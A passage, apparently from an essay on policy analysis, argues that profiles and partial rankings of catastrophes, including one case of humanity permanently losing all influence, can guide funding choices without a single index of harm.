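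The rule is sometimes too cautious. Under it, we can't rank F above the cyberattack, because the cyberattack killed 300 people and F killed nobody. We can rank more pairs by agreeing on a range of weights instead of an exact one. If everyone accepts that permanently losing all influence is as bad as some number of deaths between one million and one billion, then F is worse than A and less bad than D, but its place relative to B and C remains open.

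A government with money for only one programme can still use a profile to choose, because it only has to compare the options in front of it, and the profile shows which value judgement decides between them. This addresses the main objection to profiles and partial rankings, which is that a decision needs a single answer. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of the war in case C by two percentage points, and another would cut the chance of case F by one point. The second does more good if losing all influence is worse than 1.64 billion deaths (2 × 820 million). Ministers who disagree about exactly how bad losing all influence is may still agree on whether it is worse than that. If they don't, they have to settle the question by a vote or some other procedure, and an index would only have hidden the choice in its weights.

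A profile isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose its columns. The one above has no column for suffering among AI systems.
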